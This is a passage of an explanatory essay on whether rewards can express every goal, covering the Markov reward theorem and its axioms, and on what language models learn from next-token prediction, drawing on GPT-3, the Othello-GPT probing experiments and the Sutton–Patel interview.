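Sutton's older reward hypothesis, unlike the reward-is-enough hypothesis, is only about what a reward can express. According to Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, Sutton proposed in 2004 that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives.

The claim that rewards can express every goal and the claim that maximizing reward is enough to produce intelligence could each be true without the other. Even if every goal had a matching reward, there may be no learner good enough to develop language by maximizing one. And an agent might become intelligent by pursuing a goal that has a matching reward, even if some other goals don't.

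In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin, Abel and Dabney explain why the older claim matters for artificial intelligence. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, as McCarthy defined it, and every goal amounts to maximising some reward, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build an intelligent system. They add that the converse may hold, because a system that could achieve every goal would have to maximise reward, at least implicitly.

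### Goals as preferences

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, where a history is a record of everything the agent observed and did, in order. Since the world is uncertain, an agent can usually choose only between lotteries, each of which assigns probabilities to different histories. Having a goal then means ranking these lotteries. The ranking doesn't depend on the environment, which only limits the lotteries available. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some time onwards, the lottery it produces always ranks at least as high.

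In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a single number can represent such a ranking. It has to satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option doesn't change which is better. If you prefer an apple to a banana, you also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a toss of the same coin between a banana and chocolate.
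- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

These four axioms hold exactly when there is a utility function $u$ that gives every history a number and ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The numbers have no meaning beyond this ranking, so doubling them all or adding 5 to each doesn't affect it. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares rewards to sentences because a reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two different reward functions can express the same goal, just as two sentences can describe the same event.

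The four axioms already make the reward hypothesis trivially true. At every step, the agent's reward can be the change in the utility of its history so far. If the utility goes from 0 to 3, then to 2, then to 7, the rewards are 3, −1 and 5, which add up to the final utility of 7. But calculating a reward this way may require remembering the agent's whole history. Reinforcement learning normally uses a **Markov reward**, which depends only on the agent's latest experience and requires a fifth axiom.

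### Temporal indifference and the Markov reward theorem

Suppose a fair coin decides whether you go to a concert or a film, and you must choose in advance which one will have an hour's queue. Either way, you have a one-in-two chance of queueing. The simplest version of the fifth axiom, temporal indifference, requires that you don't mind which one the queue delays, even if you like the concert much more.

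The general version allows for impatience. Adding the same experience $t$ to the start of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1. What has already happened can therefore weaken or remove a preference between two futures, but it can't reverse it.

Bowling and colleagues proved that a ranking satisfies all five axioms exactly when some utility function ranks lotteries by expected utility and also obeys

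$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

- $t$ is a single transition, meaning one observation and the action the agent takes in response.
- $h$ is the history that comes after it, and $t \cdot h$ is the whole history, with $t$ first.
- $u$ is the utility of a history. An empty history has a utility of 0.
- $r(t)$ is the reward for the transition, which depends on nothing that happened before it.
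- $\gamma(t)$ is the discount factor, which determines how much everything after $t$ counts.

We can turn the utility of a long history into a sum of rewards by applying the rule repeatedly. If three transitions have rewards of 1, 2 and 4, and every discount factor is one half, the utility is $1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2 + \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 4 = 3$. If every factor is 1, the utility is just the total of the rewards. A factor of 0 means that later rewards don't count, as at the end of a game.

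The main step of the proof is short. In terms of utility, the fifth axiom is

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$$

Let $B$ be the empty history. Then $u(B)$ is 0 and $t \cdot B$ is $t$, so $u(t \cdot A) = u(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(A)$. We can call $u(t)$ the reward. Bowling and colleagues have also published a version of the proof that a computer can check.

The theorem neither confirms nor refutes Sutton's hypothesis. It replaces it with the question of whether all goals satisfy the five axioms. (Whether advanced AI systems would tend to satisfy them is a separate question, which coherence arguments try to answer.)

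### Goals that break the first four axioms

Completeness fails if some values can't be compared. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) suggests that happiness and justice may be one such pair, and a walk on the beach and breakfast another. Being unable to compare two options differs from being indifferent between them. Someone who was indifferent between the walk and the breakfast would choose breakfast if it came with an extra strawberry, but someone who couldn't compare them might still be unable to choose. Numbers can't represent incomparable options, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Anyone who writes a reward function therefore ranks everything, perhaps without meaning to.

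A coherent goal presumably ranks options transitively, but a group's combined preferences can easily form a cycle. This matters because AI companies train chatbots with reward models, which learn from many people's comparisons to give each answer a score. Suppose three people rank three answers as 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2. Two thirds of them prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) use such a cycle in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* to show that no set of scores can fit these preferences. In the standard model, a two-thirds preference requires a gap of about 0.69 between two scores. The three gaps around the cycle would add up to about 2.08, but the gaps between any three numbers, taken in a circle, add up to zero.

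Dong and colleagues also found that a reward model which distinguishes answers more finely loses less information but produces more of these conflicts. An intermediate level of detail often worked best on data about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes a case in which everyone prefers one of two answers, but the best-fitting linear reward gives the other a higher score. A single score for each answer could have ranked the two correctly, so this failure comes from the linear form and the fitting method.

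Independence is a bigger problem for scalar rewards, which are single numbers. Suppose outcome A gives 10 units of medicine to one town and none to another, and outcome B does the reverse. A planner wants to maximize the smaller of the two towns' expected amounts. That amount is 0 under both A and B. A fair coin toss between them gives each town 5 units on average, so the planner prefers the toss to either outcome.

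No scalar reward can express this preference. The planner ranks A and B equally, so both must have the same utility $c$. The toss then has an expected utility of $\tfrac{1}{2}c + \tfrac{1}{2}c = c$, so it must rank equally with A and B.

Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a scalar Markov reward can express this kind of objective only when one of the values is never higher than any of the others, so that the rest don't matter. More generally, they proved that a scalar Markov reward can reproduce a rule for combining several rewards only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum.

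The word "expected" is essential to the example. A planner who cared about how much the worse-off town actually receives would see no benefit in the toss, since one town would still get nothing. A single number, the amount that town receives, would express this planner's goal perfectly.

A defender of independence could reply that the first planner values a fair procedure. The toss then becomes part of the history, and "A after a fair toss" can have a higher utility than "A by decree". This is reasonable when the planner cares about the procedure. But if we redescribe the outcomes every time somebody seems to violate the axiom, nobody can violate it, and the theorem no longer rules anything out.

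Limits on averages also violate the independence axiom. Suppose a factory's expected pollution must not exceed 10 units. Plan X earns 9 and emits 12, while plan Y earns 5 and emits 8, so the owner has to prefer Y. Now suppose a coin flip decides between carrying out the chosen plan and closing the factory, which earns and emits nothing. Both gambles stay within the limit, and the owner prefers the one with X because its expected earnings are 4.5 rather than 2.5.

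Continuity fails if some outcome is infinitely bad. Suppose a robot gets 1 for finishing a task, 0 for doing nothing and −1,000,000 for causing a disaster. It will accept the task whenever the chance of disaster is below about one in a million. A larger penalty lowers this threshold but never removes it. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) showed that a goal that always puts safety first needs two numbers. The agent compares policies by the probability of staying safe and uses the other number only to break ties.

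Shakerinava and colleagues proved that, with suitable discounting, such agents always have a fixed, non-random policy that is best from every starting point, which isn't generally true under limits like the factory's. They concede that goals which allow no trade-offs may be less common in practice. Almost no two real actions carry exactly the same risk, so the robot would hardly ever consider the second number and might never leave its charging station.

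### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) defines a task in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the sequences of states and actions an agent goes through. For each definition, the paper proves that no Markov reward can express certain tasks in certain environments.

In a rough version of their main example, a robot alternates between two rooms, each with a red and a blue button. It should press red in either room and blue in the other. Let $x_R$ and $x_B$ be the rewards for red and blue in the first room, and $y_R$ and $y_B$ the rewards in the second. Ignoring discounting, the two acceptable policies earn $x_R + y_B$ and $x_B + y_R$ per round, and the two unacceptable ones earn $x_R + y_R$ and $x_B + y_B$. Both pairs add up to the same total, so the acceptable policies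 can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones.

Another example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, when the agent's state is only its location. A reward for going north would produce one acceptable policy, but no reward makes all four single-direction policies better than every policy that turns.

Abel and colleagues also include tasks that specify what to do in a place the agent never reaches. Two policies that differ only there always earn the same reward. This limitation seems less worrying, and such a task isn't a goal under the definitions in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, because both policies produce identical histories.

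The two-button task does break the fifth axiom, because which button is right in one room depends on the button pressed in the other. But a reward of 1 for changing colour expresses the task if the robot's state includes a memory of the last button it pressed. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, worked out the least memory an agent needs in problems of limited length. Roughly, the agent can treat two pasts as the same if they lead to the same present situation and the same preferences about everything that could follow.

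Expressing caution about money also often requires a reward that depends on the past. Most people would rather have $900,000 for certain than a 50% chance of $2,000,000, although the gamble is worth more on average. A utility function that rises more and more slowly with wealth can represent this preference, and it satisfies the first four axioms. But Skalse and Abate proved that, with a fixed discount factor of at least one half, no Markov reward can express the standard utility functions with this shape. Whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already won, and a Markov reward doesn't take the past into account.

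They also found that some instructions about what an agent *could* do, such as "always be able to return to the start", cannot be expressed by a single reward in every environment. In any one environment, a designer can list the states from which there is no way back and penalise them. But this requires knowing the environment in advance, which reinforcement learning is supposed to make unnecessary.

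It is hard to say how often this matters. In small random environments, Abel and colleagues sampled sets of acceptable policies and found that some sets were inexpressible under nearly all the conditions they tried. The proportion of inexpressible sets rose as the policies within a set became less alike. But people don't choose their goals by drawing policies at random, so we can infer little from these proportions about the goals people have.

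Which goals a reward can express also depends on what the reward has to do. If it only has to make one particular policy optimal, a designer can reward the agent for each action that policy would take. Skalse and Abate consider this standard too weak, since agents in complicated environments rarely find the optimal policy. The reward therefore also has to rank imperfect policies correctly.

### One number or several

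A vector reward is a list of numbers, one for each objective. In "Scalar reward is not enough", Vamplew and colleagues argued that intelligence needs vector rewards, because animals have to balance hunger, thirst, pain, reproduction and much else. Silver and colleagues had already replied to this sort of objection in "Reward is Enough", pointing out that a scalar reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives.

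Vamplew and colleagues answer that weighted sums miss some good compromises. Suppose an agent has three policies that score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives. With weights of one half each, the balanced policy gets 4 and the others get 5. Any other weights that add up to one give one of the extremes a score above 5 and leave the balanced policy at 4, so no weighted sum selects the balanced policy.

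That is true, but a scalar reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum of the original scores. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) defends adding up weighted terms on the grounds that designers can put the complications inside the terms. A term equal to the smaller of the two final scores would select (4, 4) if the agent keeps track of both. A scalar reward can therefore express more compromises than a weighted sum of the original scores, though it still can't express the planner's preference for a coin toss.

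The second argument is that separate rewards make an agent more flexible. An agent that receives one reward for food and another for safety can learn about both, and can adapt almost at once if safety suddenly becomes more important, while an agent that has only seen the combined reward has no such basis for adapting. Separate rewards do speed up learning, but reward isn't an agent's only source of information. A squirrel can see both nuts and hawks, and could learn to predict each of them whatever its reward.

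The paper's evidence from biology also supports both sides. Vamplew and colleagues show that animals have many separate drives, and that even salt intake involves signals from taste, digestion and the blood. But they accept that evolution optimises for a single objective, reproductive fitness. If so, a process with one criterion produced creatures with many drives, which is the kind of result Silver and colleagues would predict. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the reward hypothesis for the kind of goal-directed behaviour it was meant to cover, but argues that open-ended evolution involves a different kind.

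Vector rewards are more expressive than scalar ones. According to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), every set of deterministic policies can be characterised by some vector reward, including sets that no scalar reward can characterise. For the two-button task, we could count red and blue presses separately and accept only policies that score on both. However, at least one of the five axioms then no longer holds. Somebody also has to choose a rule for comparing vectors, because they have no default ranking.

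Vamplew and colleagues argue that even if a scalar reward could produce general intelligence, building it that way would carry unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour. The disaster example partly supports them, since an agent that maximises one finite number will accept some risk of disaster for a large enough gain. A vector reward lets designers forbid that trade. But it doesn't help with harms they forgot to include, and if they can identify a disaster, they can already give it an enormous penalty in a scalar reward.

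*A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) goes further and proposes replacing reward functions with separately stated goals and constraints from which agents would plan. It calls the reward hypothesis a barrier to progress on long, complicated games such as *Zelda*. This objection is about how useful rewards are, so it could be right even if a reward can express the goal of winning *Zelda*. The main attraction of Markov rewards has always been computational, because an agent can calculate the value of a long plan from the values of its parts.

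### What this means for producing intelligence

Reward could be enough to produce intelligence even though a Markov reward cannot express every goal. The "Reward is Enough" hypothesis requires one reward that calls for many abilities, not a reward for every possible goal. Winning at Go satisfies all five axioms, and AlphaZero would play Go no better if a Markov reward could also express the two-button task. For inexpressible goals to count against the hypothesis, someone would have to find an ability that develops only in pursuit of one.

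Vamplew and colleagues come closest to showing that a scalar reward is not enough when they discuss the social uses of language, such as persuading people without losing their trust. They accept that a scalar reward is enough for acquiring knowledge, imitation and simpler communication, but think sophisticated language is far more likely to come from several objectives. However, a single long-run reward could also favour keeping people's trust, since an agent that loses it will get less help later.

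An agent might also learn to pursue goals that its own reward doesn't express. A robot rewarded in training for following spoken instructions could be told to walk in a straight line in any direction it chooses. A reward based only on location and movement couldn't express that task, but the robot may have learned to follow instructions in general, including this one.

Even if rewards could express every goal, that would not help the conjecture much. A reward of 1 for opening the box with 20 switches expresses the goal perfectly, but a learner that flicks switches at random will probably starve before opening the box. Abel and colleagues studied only whether rewards can specify the right behaviour, and left open whether they can also produce the right kinds of cognition.

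## What a system learns from predicting text

A learner that flicks 20 switches at random to open a box gets no feedback until the box happens to open. A language model in training gets a correction at every word, because the text contains the right answer. With this much feedback, language models learned to translate, answer trivia questions and do sums without being set any of these tasks in training.

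### How next-token training works

Given the words "She put the kettle on to make some", a model might assign "tea" a probability of 0.25, "coffee" 0.2 and "gravel" almost nothing. If the next token is "tea", the loss depends only on the probability $p$ that the model assigned to "tea". The loss is $-\ln p$, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), so a probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39 nats and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. The training program computes the loss at every position in many long passages at once, averages the results, and slightly adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to lower that average. To write new text, a program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats.

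This loss rewards accurate probabilities and penalises overconfident ones. Suppose that "tea" follows such contexts 70% of the time and "coffee" 30%. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61 nats, while a model that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 averages 0.76. No pair of probabilities has a lower average loss than the true frequencies. To improve further, the model has to find something in the context that separates the tea cases from the coffee cases, such as an earlier mention of a teapot.

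### What a low loss can require

The knowledge that helps predict the next word varies a great deal. Predicting "are" rather than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet" requires grammar, because the verb agrees with "keys" and not with the nearest noun, "cabinet". Completing "The capital of Burkina Faso is" requires a fact, and completing "48 plus 76 is" requires arithmetic. If a model has learned only that the sum is a whole number from 0 to 198, it gives the right answer a probability of about 1 in 199, which is a loss of 5.3 nats, while a model that can add has almost no loss.

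Some continuations depend on what a character thinks. In one story, Anna puts her keys in the drawer and goes out, and Ben moves them to the shelf. If the next sentence begins "When Anna comes back, she looks for them in the", the next word is probably "drawer", although the keys are on the shelf. To predict such words reliably across many stories, a system needs some way to track what each character has seen.

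A model can sometimes reach a low loss without these abilities. It could memorise common sums, or learn that stories like Anna's usually end with the first hiding place. Sums are also rare in ordinary text. If one token in a million is the answer to a sum like this one, learning to add lowers the average loss by only about five millionths of a nat, and a small model can probably lower its loss more by using its parameters for something else.

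### GPT-3

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested how much a far larger model would learn if trained only to predict text. Their largest model, OpenAI's GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier language model of its type, and was trained on 300 billion tokens. About 60% of these came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, 22% from a second collection of web pages, 16% from books and 3% from Wikipedia.

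Brown and colleagues then gave GPT-3 tasks without any further training, so its parameters stayed fixed. In the "few-shot" tests, they put typically 10 to 100 solved examples into the context, followed by an unsolved one, and let the model continue the text.

| Task | GPT-3, few-shot | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the last word of a passage | 86.4% | 68.0% for the best earlier system |
| Trivia questions | 71.2% | 68.0% for a system that could look things up |
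| Analogies from a US college entrance exam | 65.2% | 57% for the average applicant |
| Adding two-digit numbers | 100% | about half right for a 13-billion-parameter model |
| Adding three-digit numbers | 80.2% | under 10% for the same smaller model |
| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 49.4% | 50% by guessing |

GPT-3 hadn't simply memorised the three-digit additions it was tested on. Brown and colleagues searched its training data for 2,000 of them and found only 17. Its wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which is a mistake in calculation.

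It is less clear whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the examples in its context or only recognized tasks it had already met in training. For translation, it must largely have recognized the task. But GPT-3 could also remove stray punctuation from the middle of words, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", and it succeeded 67% of the time with examples and only 8% with an instruction alone. This puzzle is so artificial that it probably didn't appear in the training text, so GPT-3 does seem to have learned it from the examples.

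GPT-3 had odd gaps in its abilities. It could almost never reverse the letters of a word, and it had trouble with questions like whether cheese will melt in the fridge, perhaps because people seldom write down what everybody knows. Brown and colleagues expected that scaling up pure prediction would eventually reach a limit, partly because a useful assistant may be better thought of as taking "goal-directed actions rather than just making predictions". They suggested adding reinforcement learning.

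Developers have since added reward training, and GPT-3's scores are now only of historical interest as a measure of what machines can do. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalls that by 2025, language models with reward training had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and could write entire working applications. The best models of 2026 are stronger still. But because these models had reward training, their successes don't show what prediction produces by itself. GPT-3's scores are much cleaner evidence of that, because it was trained only to predict text.

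### Why a base model is not goal-like

Two facts about how a base model learns suggest that it can become capable without having goals.

When a model is trained to predict text, its predictions do not change the text that determines its loss. If the text reads "The detective opened the letter" and the model expected "door", the next context still contains "letter", so the model can't steer the story towards an ending that is easy to predict. An agent that wrote its own text, and got a reward whenever the next word was predictable, could get a high reward by writing "the the the the" forever.

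Second, the loss does not depend on outcomes in the world. When a model predicts a recipe, its loss depends on the probability it gave to "two eggs", not on whether the cake rises. If a medical text recommends a useless treatment, a model gets the lowest loss by predicting that recommendation.

However, training does look ahead in a sense, so a language model computes some things early because they will be useful later. In a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, the computation at each position can draw on internal results from earlier positions. During training, an error in predicting the tenth word can therefore change what the model computes at the third. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trained small models on children's stories with and without this influence, which they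 call pre-caching. Removing it raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, although the models still learned simple syntax.

This preparation changes only the model's internal state, not the coming text, so it differs from planning. Rofin and colleagues also tested which internal features of Gemma 2, a Google language model, help to predict words up to five tokens beyond the next one. Features that mainly served later positions helped less than features that served the next word. They conclude that the model appears to look ahead because neighbouring words require similar information, not because it plans implicitly. The experiment covers one fairly small model and short distances, so it doesn't rule out planning by language models.

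A base model therefore has a training objective, but its training does not give it a goal that it represents internally or encourage it to choose words for their effects. It could still acquire something like a goal by imitating people who have goals.

### The Othello experiments

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. All the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal depends on the whole board, but a list of the moves so far doesn't include the discs' colours.

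In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million lists of Othello moves, generated by a program that chose legal moves at random. The model, Othello-GPT, received each game only as a sequence of tokens such as "C4" and "H6", drawn from a set of 60. The researchers did not tell it the rules, that there was a board, or that C4 is next to B4. After training, the move it rated most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorising games can't explain this, since the error rate was still 0.02% when the researchers retrained the model without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

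They then tested whether the model's internal activity contained information about the board. They trained a probe, a second and much smaller network, to work out from that activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The probe misclassified 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified 26% when used on an untrained model, so training had added information about the board.

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the most important test was to alter that information and check whether the model's predictions changed to match. Li and colleagues adjusted the model's internal activity until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, without changing the list of moves. The predictions then fit the altered board, with an average of 0.12 missing or extra moves per position, against 2.68 without the adjustment. The method worked just as well for boards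 that no legal game could produce, which could not have appeared in the training data.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the model encodes discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of as black or white. With these labels, a much simpler probe was right about 99.6% of squares, and adding a single set of numbers to the model's internal activity was enough to change a disc on its internal board. In the second half of the game, however, the model often settled on the correct legal moves earlier in its computation than the correct board, so it seems to have learned shortcuts as well as the board.

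Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven language models and found that their internal representations of the game matched closely. This shows that the result holds across different networks, but models that shared a shortcut would match too, so the altered discs remain the best evidence. The models did much worse when predicting two moves in a row. After training on human games, their predictions were illegal 3% to 14% of the time for one move and 22% to 37% for two.

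Richens and colleagues proved that an agent competent at enough goals must have a world model. Othello-GPT shows that the reverse doesn't hold, because it has a model of the board but no goal of winning. Its training games consisted of random moves, so no player in them was trying to win. Othello is an easy case, however, because it has exact rules and a complete record of every game.

### When good predictions come from a poor model

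A system that understands the Othello board should be able to use that understanding for a new task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this by assigning random labels to boards, training a model on a few of them and checking how it labelled the rest. Two sequences of moves that lead to the same board should get the same label. On a consistency scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer that had learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70, no better than an untrained one, which scored 0.71. Learning to predict moves did make models with other designs more consistent, but they were still far from perfect.

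Many different boards allow exactly the same next moves, and the models tended to treat such boards alike. When Vafa and colleagues trained a model to report the whole board, it often got squares wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves correct. Rofin and colleagues similarly found that probes could read squares more easily when they affected the next move. The probes still read the other squares better than chance, since those squares might matter several moves later.

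In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the movements of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions almost perfectly, even in systems not seen in training. They then trained it further on some examples of the gravitational force on a planet and had it predict the rest. A model that had learned Newton's law should have done this easily, but its predictions were poor. When they searched for a formula that fitted those predictions, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass, which leaves out distance.

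*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to the format of the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each one a separate token, so the model had to learn that interval 3,000 lies next to interval 3,001. It never learned this well, and without distances it couldn't work out forces. Liu and colleagues instead gave their model ordinary coordinates and added random noise to make the model robust.

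What the model learned depended on how many past positions it was given. With the last 100, it encoded the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. This is roughly how Johannes Kepler described orbits, as curves to be continued. With only the last two, it encoded the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well, as in Newton's physics. The Kepler-like model made better predictions because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

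I would not conclude from this that limiting a model's memory generally leads it to learn physical laws. Liu and colleagues chose a memory of two positions because they already knew that Newton's equations need only two. In their simplified solar system, the force also depends only on the planet's position, which the model receives as input. They did not repeat the test of transfer to a new task. More generally, a model trained to predict learns whatever lowers the loss most easily. Sometimes this is the mechanism behind the data, as with most of the Othello board, and sometimes it is only a set of patterns that fit the data well.

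Varied data should make shortcuts less useful, since a shortcut that works for predicting orbits won't help with recipes. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) suggests that predicting sufficiently diverse text may teach a system a mixture of models, covering actions, physical change and interactions. It adds that training on records of actions and their results can further improve how well a model predicts consequences.

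### Sutton and Patel

In a 2025 interview, Patel's *Richard Sutton*, Sutton argued that language models are the wrong starting point for artificial intelligence. He said that having a goal is "the essence of intelligence". Patel answered that language models do have a goal, which is to predict the next token. Sutton replied that this is not a goal because it "doesn't change the world". Predicting the tokens that arrive has no influence on them. Patel accepted that it isn't a goal about the external world.

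Sutton is right about base models, for the reasons above, and what Patel named is only a training objective. But Sutton's claim that such a model isn't intelligent follows from his definition of intelligence, not from anything the model fails to do. He took that definition from McCarthy, who allowed the user to supply the goal. By that standard, GPT-3 shows some intelligence when it completes a user's analogy.

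#### What people say and what will happen

Sutton next objected that language models have no model of the world themselves and only mimic beings who do. In his view, they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Patel thought that imitating trillions of tokens of internet text required building a model of the world.

The experiments count against Sutton's version of this contrast. Othello-GPT learned from random moves, so it had no player's understanding to mimic, yet it still encoded the effects of each move on the board. The orbit model predicted what would happen to planets, using the same training method as a language model. Ordinary text reflects both the people who write it and the events they describe, since what people write in match reports, laboratory notes and weather records depends partly on what happened.

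Sutton's contrast does matter where people are wrong. If most writers believe a myth, a model gets the lowest loss by predicting the myth, and no experience will correct it. Patel was also too quick to call language models' world models "very robust". In the later reflections, Patel supports a similar claim by describing the experience of learning biology and history from language models. Good answers are weaker evidence of a world model than the experiment with altered discs, because a system can predict well with a poor grasp of the underlying law, as the orbit model did.

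Patel came to think that whether to call this a "world model" is largely a semantic question, and complained that Sutton's side defines the term by the process it thinks necessary to build one. That complaint is fair, because a world model is information that supports certain predictions, however the system acquired it. But the dispute is also partly empirical, since Vafa and colleagues' tests could have come out either way. It also matters whether a model can use what it learned on a new problem, whatever we call that knowledge.

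#### Surprise and learning on the job

Sutton also argued that a language model makes no real prediction about how a person will respond to it, because it won't be surprised by the response and won't change as a result. Patel pointed out that one can ask the model what the user might say. Sutton agreed that it would answer well, but said the answer was not a prediction in the substantive sense.

A base model does predict other people's replies, since it assigns probabilities to every speaker's words in a dialogue. During training, a surprising word changes its parameters more than an expected one, but after training the parameters usually stay fixed. The model can still adapt to what is in its context, as GPT-3 did with the punctuation puzzle, and Patel gave the example of a model that abandons a failing approach to a maths problem. But this adaptation disappears with the context. Sutton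 has found a real limitation, which Patel also takes seriously, but it concerns learning after training rather than prediction, and developers could remove it without giving the model a goal.

The method can also be applied to more than people's words. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026), a language model receives a history of events in a simulated environment, the current observation and the action just taken, and has to predict the next observation. Predicting how the world will respond to an action is what Sutton said was missing.

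#### Is prediction a useful start?

Patel proposed a compromise in which a model learns to make reasonable first attempts by imitation, then learns from experience which of them work. Sutton rejected this, arguing that prior knowledge has to be about something one can check, and that without a goal there is no right thing to say in a conversation. He added that in the history of artificial intelligence, starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly in practice, because researchers become attached to it and lose to others whose methods learn from experience.

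Patel later answers that it doesn't matter whether imitation is itself knowledge of the truth, as long as it helps the model learn from the truth afterwards. The olympiad results support this. A learner that tries random symbols will almost never write a correct proof, so like the learner with the 20 switches it has nothing to learn from, while a model that imitates mathematicians will sometimes succeed. Patel also says that one *couldn't* have reached these results from scratch, which is plausible, but the results don't establish it. AlphaZero learned without human games and became better than AlphaGo, which had started from them and was already superhuman. Patel accepts that a system without human data may eventually do better, and compares human data to fossil fuels, which run out but may be needed to reach what comes next.

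They also disagreed about children. Patel said that children begin by imitating, and cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's argument that nobody could work out alone how to hunt seals in the Arctic, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed that people learn to hunt seals this way, but regarded such learning as a thin layer on top of trial and error and prediction, which people share with squirrels. No animal receives examples of the muscle movements it should make. This is a good reason to doubt that language models learn as animals do, but it doesn't show that only animals' methods lead to intelligence. As Patel noted, these systems can solve difficult maths problems, which almost no animal can, but lack the continual learning that all mammals have.

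Patel also describes imitation as reinforcement learning with a very short horizon, in which each episode lasts for one token and the reward depends on how well the model predicted that token. One can write the mathematics this way, but nothing the model does in a one-token episode can affect a later reward. The comparison makes the two methods look more alike but also supports Sutton's original point that predicting text isn't a goal about the world.

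#### Where Sutton's own agent gets its model

Later in the interview, Sutton described the four parts of an agent: a policy, an estimate of how well things are going, a sense of the present situation, and a model of what follows from each action. Sutton said of the model, "It's not learned from reward." The agent learns the model from everything it senses when it acts, and reward is only a small though crucial part of what the model has to cover.

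This brings Sutton much closer to the defenders of prediction than the rest of the interview suggests. Even in an agent built to maximise reward, knowledge of how the world works comes from predicting. The agent needs the reward because predictions alone don't determine which action to choose. So for Sutton, the main fault of a language model's training must lie in the data, which records what other people did, rather than in the use of prediction.

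Suppose a strong drug helps patients, but doctors give it mainly to the sickest. In the records, patients who got the drug die more often, so a system that learns only from those records may predict that the drug makes death more likely. An agent that tried the drug on patients chosen at random would find out that it helps. But people have already run many such trials and published the results, and a language model can learn from those without treating anybody. A system gains the most from acting for itself when nobody has done the experiment yet, or when the answer depends on local details that nobody wrote down, such as what a particular client likes.

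## How a text predictor comes to act as if it had goals

The people who wrote a base model's training text usually chose their words for their effects, such as selling a car, winning an argument or getting a refund. Training on that text doesn't encourage the model to choose words this way, but if it continues such text accurately, it will produce more sales pitches, arguments and complaints. Users can make its output look even more goal-directed by asking it to continue a record of a successful attempt or by connecting it to a program that carries out what it writes.

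### Learning about aims from text

Suppose a story says that Maria wants her brother to agree to sell the family house, and that he cares only about their mother's comfort. In the next sentence, Maria will probably mention a warm flat near the hospital. To predict this, a model has to relate what Maria wants and believes to what she says, but it doesn't have to want the house sold.

Andreas (2022) argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* that, while predicting text, language models sometimes infer a rough, partial representation of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the author or of people in the text. In his account, this representation then affects what the model writes next, much as a person's intentions affect what they say.

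Andreas illustrated the idea with 10,000 articles from an imaginary encyclopedia, each consisting of ten statements by one author. A third of the authors believed one set of statements, a third believed a different set, and a third believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. The articles weren't labeled by kind of author. A small network trained on them learned to generate articles that each matched one kind of author, with the three kinds appearing in roughly equal numbers.

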